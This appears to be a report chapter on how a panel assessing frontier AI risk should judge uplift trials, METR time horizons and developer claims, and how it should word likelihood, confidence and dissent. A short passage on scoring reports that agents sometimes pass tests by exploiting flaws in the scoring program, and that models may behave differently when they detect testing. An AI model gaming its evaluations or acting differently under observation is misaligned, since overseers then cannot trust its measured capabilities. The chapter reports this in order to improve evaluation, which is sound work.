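The trial also left open why the models helped so little. One possible explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by hand and a chatbot cannot easily teach. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that the models had often given bad advice. In the DNA task, 60 people in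 the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

That figure may make the novices look more capable than they were, because people who chose well may also have been more skilled at the bench. Even so, it weakens the case that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, which suggests that a new trial could find more uplift. That prediction is based on old transcripts, and only another trial can test it.

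No completed laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been made public by the end of November 2026. Trials of written plans are easier to run. In November, the AI company Reflection published one in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Nine of the ten people who used its model, Beam, scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection says that the difference is not statistically significant and that it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

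### Sixteen hours or more

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. It gives the model more than a hundred software tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simple form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult the tasks are in human time, not how long the model can work unattended.

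In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide because estimating the horizon requires tasks that the model fails. If a model passes most one-day tasks and fails most two-day tasks, the fitted curve must cross 50% between them, but if it passes nearly everything, many values of *h* fit about equally well. AISI had the same problem with its short cyber tasks, where the newer Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt.

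METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so the upper limit of 55 hours is even less reliable than the lower limit of 8.5. The most useful part of the estimate is "at least 16 hours". A panel should not use the interval's midpoint, about 32 hours, to calculate how fast models are improving.

METR's human experts have about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge, as a new contractor would. Someone who already knows the system might finish a 16-hour task in less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that models did worse on messier work, so the horizon could overstate how well they would handle an ordinary two-day job.

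### Errors that no interval covers

The intervals in these examples describe sampling error, the chance variation in which attempts, people or tasks the researchers observed. AISI could reduce it by running more attempts. With 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would narrow to within about three percentage points of 30%. More attempts would not reduce the uncertainty about performance against a defended network, because the simulated network has no defenders.

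Weak elicitation usually makes a model look less capable than it is. AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. Results can also be low because people use the models poorly. In Zhang's study, models working alone often beat novices using the same models, and 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A criminal who practised might get much more out of the model than these participants did.

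Contamination, by contrast, inflates scores, because a model trained on the test questions may repeat answers it could not have worked out. METR keeps some of its tasks private for this reason and uses outside hosts for open models only if the hosts retain no data. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Secrecy would help keep the questions out of training data, but it would also prevent outside scientists from checking the quality of the questions.

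Scoring can fail too. An agent sometimes passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR has human reviewers check suspicious runs. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis that had affected published measurements. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Errors are hardest to correct when the test task differs from the real threat, because nobody can be sure which way the difference biases the result. The laboratory trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would have made success harder. It also limited participants to four hours a day for eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker could take a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to infer real-world effects from capability tests as a question on which specialists have reached no consensus.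 A panel can still write down each difference and which way it probably biases the result, which is more useful to a minister than a general warning that tests have limits.

### Evidence from developers

A synthesis panel cannot ignore what companies report, because companies ran some of the only uplift trials on recent models. The panel therefore has to decide how much of these reports to believe. Its safeguards against capture should deal with the separate question of whether this dependence could give companies influence over the panel.

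Missing detail is the most common reason for caution. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that checked developers' reports against a standard list of what a chemical or biological test report should contain. No report included everything on the list. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks companies to publish how people did alone, how the model did alone and how the two did together, along with the uplift ratio and its interval. If a company gives the raw counts, a panel without a laboratory can calculate the interval in a few minutes. For example, one of ten Beam users scored above zero. The Wilson interval for that result is about 2% to 40%, which offers little reassurance about a weapon that could kill many people.

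The panel should also look at what the company compared its model with. Reflection chose Kimi K3 because it wanted to know how much risk Beam's release would add. That comparison makes sense if people can already use Kimi K3, but it does not show how much either model helps compared with the internet alone. If every developer used its latest rival as the baseline, each could truthfully report little added risk while the total risk kept growing. Comparing models can also provide evidence of progress from one to the next. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study on a single programming task, gave people one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and found that those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

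A company's admission that its model is dangerous generally deserves more trust than its assurance that the model is safe, because the admission may reduce sales or delay a release. Amazon's researchers, for example, reported uplift for radiological weapons when finding none would have been more convenient. But a company may also gain from advertising how powerful its model is. Results are easier to trust if the researchers decided in advance what would count as dangerous, as Gupta and colleagues recommend, because the company cannot then change the criteria after seeing the data.

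The panel should find out who funded a study and what influence they had over it. An industry body set up by AI developers helped fund the laboratory trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, though the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The researchers registered their main measure beforehand, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in. These precautions make it hard to see how a funder could have biased the main result, but they would not have stopped the board from withholding it.

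Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when they worked separately. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It got 4.2 months using METR's results on software tasks. The tasks and testers differed, so a flaw in one set of tests probably does not explain both figures. The trials by Amazon and Reflection are not fully independent, because Nemesys Insights helped devise the scoring for both.

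The panel can ask a testing institute with access to the model to repeat a small part of the company's work. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but they can show that a reassuring figure is wrong. Suppose a company reports that its model completes an attack in 1% of attempts, and the institute sees three successes in ten. If the company's figure were right, three or more successes would occur about once in 9,000 such tests. The company may have been careless, or it may have allowed the model fewer tokens than the institute did, and the minister would need to know which before the release.

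## Wording likelihood, confidence and disagreement

The laboratory trial with 153 novices produced many numbers, but a minister will probably read one sentence about it. A hurried draft might run:

> AI is likely to help novices create biological weapons, although evidence remains limited.

Few experts would object to this, because it commits them to so little. "Likely" might describe the chance that AI helps at all, or the chance that a novice with AI ends up with a weapon. "AI" takes in models that nobody has tested. "Limited" might mean that few studies exist or that the existing ones conflict. A more careful draft would be longer:

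> The leading models of mid-2025 likely (66–100%) gave novices some advantage over internet search on laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. We have low confidence in this finding because it rests mainly on one trial. Few people in either group finished, and the researchers chose the supporting analysis after seeing how few had. We do not know how much newer models would help.

Likelihood is how probable a panel thinks an outcome is, and confidence is how good it thinks the evidence is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A panel might also give a 50% chance that an untested model can write working malware, because it has no reason to lean either way. A week of testing could move that second figure close to 0% or 100%, while more study of the coin would not change the first. A minister who sees only "50%" cannot tell whether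 the week of testing is worth paying for.

Keeping the likelihood and confidence ratings separate also stops readers from counting one doubt twice. Doubts about the method belong in the confidence rating. The trial's analysis gave an 85.5% probability that AI had helped, which fits "likely". If a panel that distrusts the analysis lowers the rating to "more likely than not" and also reports low confidence, a careful reader will discount the finding again for the same weakness.

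Climate assessors usually reserve likelihood terms for findings in which they have high confidence. An AI panel that did the same would rarely state likelihoods, because it would have high confidence in few of its findings. It should probably rate both likelihood and confidence, and explain any low confidence rating.

### Three meanings of "likely"

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ran from 20% to 80%, although all had agreed to the sentence.

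Official scales are meant to prevent this by tying words to numbers. IPCC authors use the scale in Mastrandrea and colleagues' (2010) guidance note on the treatment of uncertainty. American intelligence agencies follow a 2015 directive, ICD 203, and British ones use a "probability yardstick".

| IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain, 99–100% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95–100% |
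| Very likely, 90–100% | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% |
| Likely, 66–100% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% |
| About as likely as not, 33–66% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40–50% |
| Unlikely, 0–33% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% |
| Very unlikely, 0–10% | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, 0–5% |

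The IPCC's bands overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The IPCC also allows the terms "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The American bands meet at their edges, while the British ones leave gaps, which discourages arguments over whether a chance is 76% or 79%.

These differences could mislead an official who moves between fields. An 85% chance is "very likely" to US intelligence agencies but only "likely" in a climate report. A 60% chance is "likely" to both countries' intelligence agencies but "about as likely as not" to the IPCC. An AI panel could adopt any of the three scales, provided it prints the number beside the word.

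IPCC authors rate confidence on a separate five-level scale, from "very low" to "very high". The ratings reflect the quantity and quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts, according to *ClimateX* (2023), which tested whether language models could predict them. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) notes that findings with "very low" confidence rarely reach the final reports. IPCC guidance tells authors to present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and to explain why they are doing so. Biological weapons are a matter of major concern, so an AI panel could publish low-confidence findings about them and still follow this guidance.

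The American directive requires analysts to state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. A busy reader who sees "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might remember the word "high" and think an attack is likely.

Medicine has a widely used scale for the certainty of evidence but not a matching one for likelihood. Under GRADE, which many health bodies use, reviewers rate certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, indirectness (a mismatch between what researchers studied and what the reader needs to know) and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. Evidence from observational studies starts at low, and reviewers can raise the rating, for instance if the effect is very large.

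The novice trial would start with a rating of high. It would lose at least one level for imprecision, because the interval around its main result was so wide, and at least another for indirectness, because participants performed substitute tasks using models that companies have since replaced. The final rating would be low or worse, and readers could see the reason for each reduction. An AI panel could use this method almost unchanged.

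GRADE's vocabulary is harder to adopt. Santesso and colleagues (2020), in guidance on writing medical reviews, recommend "probably" for evidence of moderate certainty and "may" for evidence of low certainty. American intelligence analysts use "probably" to mean a chance of 55% to 80%. Health officials and security officials both read reports on AI and biological weapons, and they could interpret the word differently.

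### What readers make of the words

A published scale does not ensure that readers use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 people sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each conveyed. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, lower for "very likely" and higher for "very unlikely". The readers' politics and views on climate change also affected their answers.

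Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the work with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and again found that readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. When the sentence included the numerical range, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", readers came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished better between neighbouring terms.

Where a report gives the numbers for its probability terms seems to matter a great deal. Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the American intelligence scale on 924 people online. With no definitions, 32% of answers matched the official bands. Putting the range in brackets after each term raised this to 66%, though about a third of answers were still wrong. A link to the full table or a pop-up note brought no substantial improvement, so a panel that defines its terms in an annex has done little for most readers.

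These findings probably apply to AI too, since they are more about ordinary words than about climate. However, the participants were mostly members of the public, and ministers have advisers who can look up definitions. Readers' tendency to interpret terms as closer to 50% than intended causes the most trouble with rare disasters. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 25% will badly overestimate a risk that the panel put at 1%. The IPCC's band for "very unlikely" is also too wide to describe such risks, because it covers both one in ten and one in a million. If a panel has a numerical estimate for a severe outcome, it should include it in the report.

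### "Cannot rule out"

Bengio and colleagues give three different descriptions of the test results that led companies to add safeguards in 2025. In their list of key developments, they write that testing "could not rule out" that the models could "meaningfully help" novices develop biological weapons. The executive summary says developers could not exclude the possibility that the models could "assist" novices, and the introduction says developers were unable to "confidently" rule this out. Meaningful help is a much higher bar than assistance, since ordinary reference books can also assist a novice. Adding "confidently" also changes the meaning, because a developer who cannot confidently rule something out may still think it improbable.

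A tester who writes "cannot rule out" says only that the probability is not low enough to dismiss. The reader does not learn whether it is 2% or 90%, or what the tester would have accepted as low enough. The phrase also becomes easier to use as the evidence gets weaker, since a company that ran no tests could truthfully apply it to any danger.

Sometimes the phrase mainly reflects the testing budget. Ten straight failures leave the upper bound on a model's success rate at 26%. Testers would need about 300 straight failures to bring it down to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

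Developers face the same problem when they argue that a model is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. One claim in that safety case is that a model would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The paper points out that nobody can make such claims with certainty, and looks at ways to attach a level of confidence to them. If no developer can fully exclude harm, "cannot rule out" is true of every capable model, and the phrase does not help a minister tell one from another.

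The IPCC used the phrase much better in its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change. It stated that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. It attached a rating of low confidence and gave the reason, deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave. The reader learns the size of the outcome, the condition for it and the source of the doubt. An AI panel could add the threshold for ruling the outcome out. With invented figures, the result might read:

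> We would have ruled out meaningful help if the trial had shown that the model raised novices' completion rate by less than 5 percentage points. The best estimate is 8 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 20. A trial four times as large would halve the interval's width.

A minister can now see that the evidence leans towards AI giving some help, and what it would take to learn more. If no suitable trial exists, "nobody has tested this" is shorter and more informative than "we cannot rule it out".

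### Ranges and scenarios

Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to be only as precise as the evidence allows. Authors who cannot give a probability may be able to give a range. Failing that, they can state an order of magnitude or the direction of a change, or at least explain what the outcome depends on.

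The United Nations panel gives a range of forecasts for AI's effect on the economy. Conservative forecasts are that AI will add less than 1% to total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. Intermediate forecasts are that gross domestic product will be 5% to 7% higher. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

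The panel makes this wide range more useful by reporting where forecasters disagree. In a large survey of economists, AI researchers and other forecasters, most of the disagreement remained even when respondents assumed the same AI progress, because they differed on how labour markets would absorb the technology. A finance ministry that wants a narrower range would therefore learn more by studying its own labour market than by waiting for better forecasts of AI.

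Bengio and colleagues use four OECD scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. Progress could stall, leaving systems that do some hours-long tasks quickly but unreliably. It could slow, which would still produce useful assistants. If it continues at the recent pace, systems could complete many professional computer tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, they could match or surpass people in cognitive work generally. Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and find little expert consensus on which is most likely.

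Scenarios let a minister check whether a policy depends on one view of the future. For example, a licensing rule that takes four years to introduce may be adequate if progress stalls but useless if it accelerates. But four scenarios printed side by side look equally probable, although nobody has claimed they are. Calling them "plausible" does not solve this, because the word could mean a 5% chance or a 50% one.

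The same report does give probabilities for some questions. In a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Superforecasters, people skilled at predicting events in many fields, gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues rightly print both figures, because an average of 14% would hide the disagreement. They add that "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. They don't say which group they mean, but it must be the superforecasters, since the specialists had started at 20%.

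The UN panel's report contains no defined scale for likelihood or confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out none in its introductory pages or in its section on capabilities by 2030. It uses "likely" both for a forecast, that AI will automate many cognitive tasks, and for a claim about the present, that adoption is below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In either case, a reader cannot tell whether "likely" means 55% or 95%.

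The UN panel lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including labour markets, economy-wide productivity and the malicious use of biology. The list roughly marks whole subjects as low-confidence, but readers cannot use it to judge how far to trust a particular sentence about them.

### Measuring what experts do not know

Experts asked for probabilities will give numbers even when there is little evidence. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts. For 18 of 24 types of risk, their mean estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took further precautions. A mean of 10% could mean that everyone said about 10%, or that a tenth of the experts were nearly certain and the rest saw no danger. "Catastrophic" also covered anything from $100 billion in damage to a million deaths, and a minister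 would prepare very differently for those.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe or human extinction.) Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judged from those three sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so Lohn gives that outcome a Belief of 1/6. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because only the two blank sides count against it. The gap between Belief and Plausibility corresponds to the three unseen sides.

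For an AI catastrophe, each expert would give three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). From these,

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

In an earlier study, a group of worried experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%. One expert could reach this figure with *C* at 0.25, *N* at 0.75 and no ignorance, for a Plausibility of 25%. Another could reach it with *C* at 0.001, *N* at 0.003 and ignorance at 0.996, for a Plausibility of 99.7%. The second expert knows almost nothing either way, but a panel that recorded only "25%" could not distinguish the two experts.

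People can also give very different probabilities of catastrophe while agreeing on the evidence for it. The sceptics in that study put the chance at 0.1%, which is 250 times lower than the other group's estimate, but Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they do not know. A panel in that position should spend its time on the evidence against catastrophe.

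However, the formula for probability needs to be used with care. If an expert has a little evidence for catastrophe and none against, it gives a probability of 100%, no matter how much they don't know. This happens because the formula relies on the assumption that the unseen part of the die resembles the visible part, which becomes weaker as more of the die is unseen.

Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and both treat the rest as ignorance. If their evidence is independent, their joint Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 32%, higher than either expert's own. If they instead treat the rest as certainty that no catastrophe will occur, joint Belief falls to about 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. Members of a synthesis panel mostly read the same papers, so their evidence is not independent. For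 such cases, Lohn recommends a form of pooling that gives close to an average. He acknowledges that the rules can produce strange and varied answers.

A panel can adopt the useful part of the proposal without the arithmetic. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. A panel that does publish Plausibility should never publish it alone, because a figure of 99.7% means only that the panel cannot rule the outcome out, yet it would look frightening in a headline.

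### Consensus and dissent

Kent's colleagues could agree on a sentence because each gave it a different meaning. The disclaimer in the UN panel's report can also hide disagreement. It states that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings ("unilateral" was presumably meant to be "unanimous"). Because the clause covers the report as a whole, a reader cannot tell which findings all forty members accept and which ones some reject.

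Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University object that the result is a "smoothed broad consensus". They want the panel to set out competing views with the basis for each, and to use calibrated language to show how strong the evidence for each is. A passage on elections in the UN report supports their complaint. It states that some experts associate recent cases with AI-enabled interference while others contest this, but it does not give the number of experts on each side or their reasons.

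There is still a good case for a consensus text. The UN panel includes experts from the United States, China and Russia, and those governments would struggle to dismiss a finding that all the experts had accepted. Members who must agree on a sentence have to answer one another's objections, and some will give up a position they would have defended in a separate statement. Consensus also prevents a lone member, perhaps one with ties to a company, from giving ministers an excuse to delay.

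This case is strongest if readers understand that a consensus finding is the minimum that every member would accept, but they are more likely to take it for the panel's best estimate. A panel could avoid much of this confusion by labelling its consensus findings as a minimum and stating beside them what some members would add.

When members split into groups with different views, the panel can report how many hold each view and why, without naming anyone. For example, it might report that six of its nine biosecurity specialists expect the next generation of models to help novices substantially, because the models now correct users' mistakes, while the other three do not, because novices still lack practical skill. The reasons are the valuable part because a minister can use them to identify which experiment would settle the disagreement.

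A recorded dissent suits a small minority with a specific objection. The panel keeps its main finding and states beside it who rejects it and why. Readers may, however, give one dissenter as much weight as the other 39 members. Members who reject the panel's whole approach may prefer to publish a minority report. This is a last resort, because the majority no longer has to answer them in its own text and each government can quote whichever document it likes.

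### The estimate on Iraq

When American intelligence agencies disagree, they record which agency dissented, but their October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons shows how easily those dissents get lost. In the classified text, the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were probably not for enriching uranium. Air Force intelligence did not accept that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological agents.

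A few days later, the CIA released an unclassified version for the public. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two texts in its 2004 inquiry. The public version dropped phrases such as "we judge", which had marked statements as opinions. It kept an estimate of the size of Iraq's chemical stockpile but left out the agencies' warning that they had little specific information about the stockpile. It also omitted the Air Force's objection. Readers learned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but not that these included the department with the most expertise in enriching uranium.

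Members of Congress could read the classified text, including the dissents, but few did. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary.

Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The State Department's bureau was right to doubt the nuclear finding, but no agency dissented from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Recording dissent preserves members' doubts but does not protect against an error they all share.

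An AI panel writes a long report and a short summary, and it can unintentionally leave a caveat out of the summary. In its executive summary, the UN panel warns that AI may allow novices to misuse biotechnology, but it states only near the end of the report that the extent of the biological risk remains poorly understood. When a panel includes a finding in its summary, it should also include the confidence rating and any dissent.

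### Why consensus can leave out the extremes

Dissent about the worst case is especially easy to overlook. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, whereas the upper figure in its previous report was 88. The new range left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because the available models could not represent them. The IPCC wrote that it could not exclude larger values, but most readers will remember the range better than that caveat.

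*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer et al., 2007) uses this case to argue that emphasizing agreement can keep poorly understood processes out of the headline numbers. Scientists may agree on a modelled range but not on any figure for what the models omit, so the omitted part is counted as zero. The paper argues that once governments accept the basic science, they need a full account of the uncertainty more than they need further consensus.

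In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Brysse and colleagues (2013) proposed a wider explanation, arguing that scientists value restraint and fear being called alarmist more than being called too cautious. They pointed to several climate projections that later observations had matched or exceeded. Examples chosen after the event cannot show how common the bias is, and the IPCC has also erred in the other direction. Its 2007 report wrongly rated the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as very high.

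The argument applies only partly to AI. The UN panel does mention extremes, and warns in its summary that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Some AI researchers are far less reluctant to sound alarming than the climate scientists whom Brysse and colleagues describe. But agreeing on the size of a risk is difficult in both fields, because forty people can accept "may" without agreeing whether it means one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

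A panel could collect its members' estimates privately before they discuss a draft, then publish the highest and lowest with the reasons for each. The members would not have to agree on a number, and a minister would learn how bad some of them think the outcome could be.

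## Whether admitting uncertainty costs a panel trust and influence

Publishing panel members' highest and lowest estimates gives a minister's opponents more to quote. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on how people react when experts admit uncertainty. Most studied members of the public and covered topics such as vaccines or sea level. Experiments with officials are much rarer, and none appears to have tested reactions to a panel's findings on frontier AI.

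### The case for candour and the case against it

A panel on frontier AI will almost certainly have to correct itself, because companies release new models every few months. If it writes that AI gives novices no help in the laboratory and a later trial finds that it does help, readers will reasonably trust the panel's next flat statement less. The panel will need that trust the following year, perhaps for a more important finding. If it had instead written that the help was probably modest and the evidence limited, the same trial would look like progress on a question it had left open.

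Admitting uncertainty also lets decision-makers hedge. Suppose filters on a new model would reduce its benefits to society by 10 units but prevent 200 units of harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. The filters are worth having if the probability of danger is above 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. A minister told only that the probability is "about 3%" will leave them out. If the panel adds that it could be anywhere from 1% to 15%, the minister might still leave them out for now, but has a reason to pay for another week of testing, because the result could push the estimate above 5%.

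The case against admitting uncertainty is that it can weaken a panel's advice. Opponents of a new rule can quote the panel's admission that a finding might be wrong instead of refuting the finding. Officials have to defend a yes-or-no decision in parliament or in court, and many want a clear answer to base it on. President Lyndon Johnson, given an economic forecast as a range, is said to have replied that ranges are for cattle. Doubt also favours whoever gains from delay. If a government does nothing, the company releases its model as planned, so "nobody knows enough to act" is an argument for the company even when the evidence is evenly balanced.

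Opponents can quote a panel's admission of uncertainty on the day a report is published, but the panel benefits from it only when new evidence arrives. A panel that reports every year therefore has more to gain from admitting uncertainty than a task force that will close before anyone can check its work.

### Ranges and vague caveats

How experts express uncertainty seems to matter more than whether they admit it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in the UK for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single number, another saw the number with a range, and a third saw the number with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and it could be "somewhat higher or lower".

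On a seven-point scale, people rated their trust in the bare number at 4.52 on average, in the number with a range at 4.31, and in the number with the vague sentence at 3.51. The difference between the first two scores is small enough that it could be due to chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report was about the same with the bare number (4.55) and the range (4.58), but fell to 4.19 with the vague sentence.

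Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's *d*:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) ÷ standard deviation

Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by a *d* of 0.15, and adding the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Trust in the source fell less, by 0.03 with the range and 0.21 with the vague sentence. If scores follow a bell curve, a random reader of the bare number would trust the number more than a random reader of the vague version would about 65% of the time, compared with about 54% for the range and 50% if there were no effect.

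People rated the number as more uncertain when they read the vague sentence than when they read the range, so they may have assumed that the sentence implied a larger error. In the third experiment, people who read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a wide range from 17,000 to 215,000, trusted that number about as much as people who read the figure alone. Trust fell when the same range appeared without the central estimate or was written as ±99,000. An AI panel would therefore do better to write "30%, with a plausible range of 11% to 60%" than "between 11% and 60%".

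The fourth experiment used migration figures, a more divisive topic for the British public than tigers. People hostile to immigration trusted every version less than others did, but the caveats affected both groups in the same way.

The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a story about unemployment were randomly shown a rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, those who had seen the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the other readers did. (The group sizes given in the paper add up to only 1,453.) The result is encouraging but limited, because nearly three-quarters of the respondents were men and most already thought highly of the statisticians. The live test also left out the vague sentence,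 the wording that had done the most damage online.

Larger studies have found similar results. In a survey experiment with 10,519 people, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found that giving a range around COVID-19 statistics might slightly lower trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the 28 studies had found no effect.

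The average effect on trust can be near zero even when readers react strongly in opposite directions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A panel might lose the second group's trust without any change in its average rating.

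In 2019, Howe and colleagues tested how a representative sample of 1,174 American adults reacted to uncertainty in scientific predictions, as described in Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Some participants read that global warming would raise the sea by about 4 feet over the next century. Others also read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7, and the share of this group who reported high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher. The study also tested what happens when experts give a range and then admit that they can't predict something else, and readers seem to react badly to that.

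Half the participants then read an extra sentence saying that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways. According to Stanford News, this brought high trust to 4.9 points below its level among people who had seen only the 4-foot estimate. But *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) lists the result with the extra sentence as not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that the admission cancelled the gain from the range than that it left scientists less trusted than if they had offered no caveat.

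The extra sentence about storms was accurate, and AI panels often have to make similar statements. For example, "We do not know how the next generation of models will behave" is true and sets no upper limit on what those models might do.

People also distinguish between uncertain advice and an unsure adviser. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people made forecasts with an adviser's help. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, a probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, more of them picked the one whose advice was uncertain.

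Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception. Participants disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably". Official likelihood scales rely on such words, which is another reason to print the numerical probability beside them.

### Disagreement among experts

Reporting that experts disagree looks riskier than giving a range. Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 publications, with 68 experiments and 38,947 participants, and sorted statements of uncertainty into four types. In 17 of the publications, reporting disagreement among experts or studies had a negative effect, such as lower credibility or weaker belief in the message. Giving ranges or probabilities had positive effects in seven publications, and the review reported negative effects in none. Admitting gaps in knowledge had mixed effects. Few researchers had tested general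 reminders that later findings may change the conclusions.

The review's table contains some exceptions to this clear pattern. In a 1995 experiment, giving a range raised trust in the source but lowered its perceived expertise. In a 2006 experiment, disagreement improved readers' view of the state of scientific knowledge. Some of the 17 negative results are also less worrying than they sound, because in several publications readers mainly came to see scientists as less certain. People who have just read that experts disagree ought to reach that conclusion, and it is a problem only if the disagreement is false or exaggerated.

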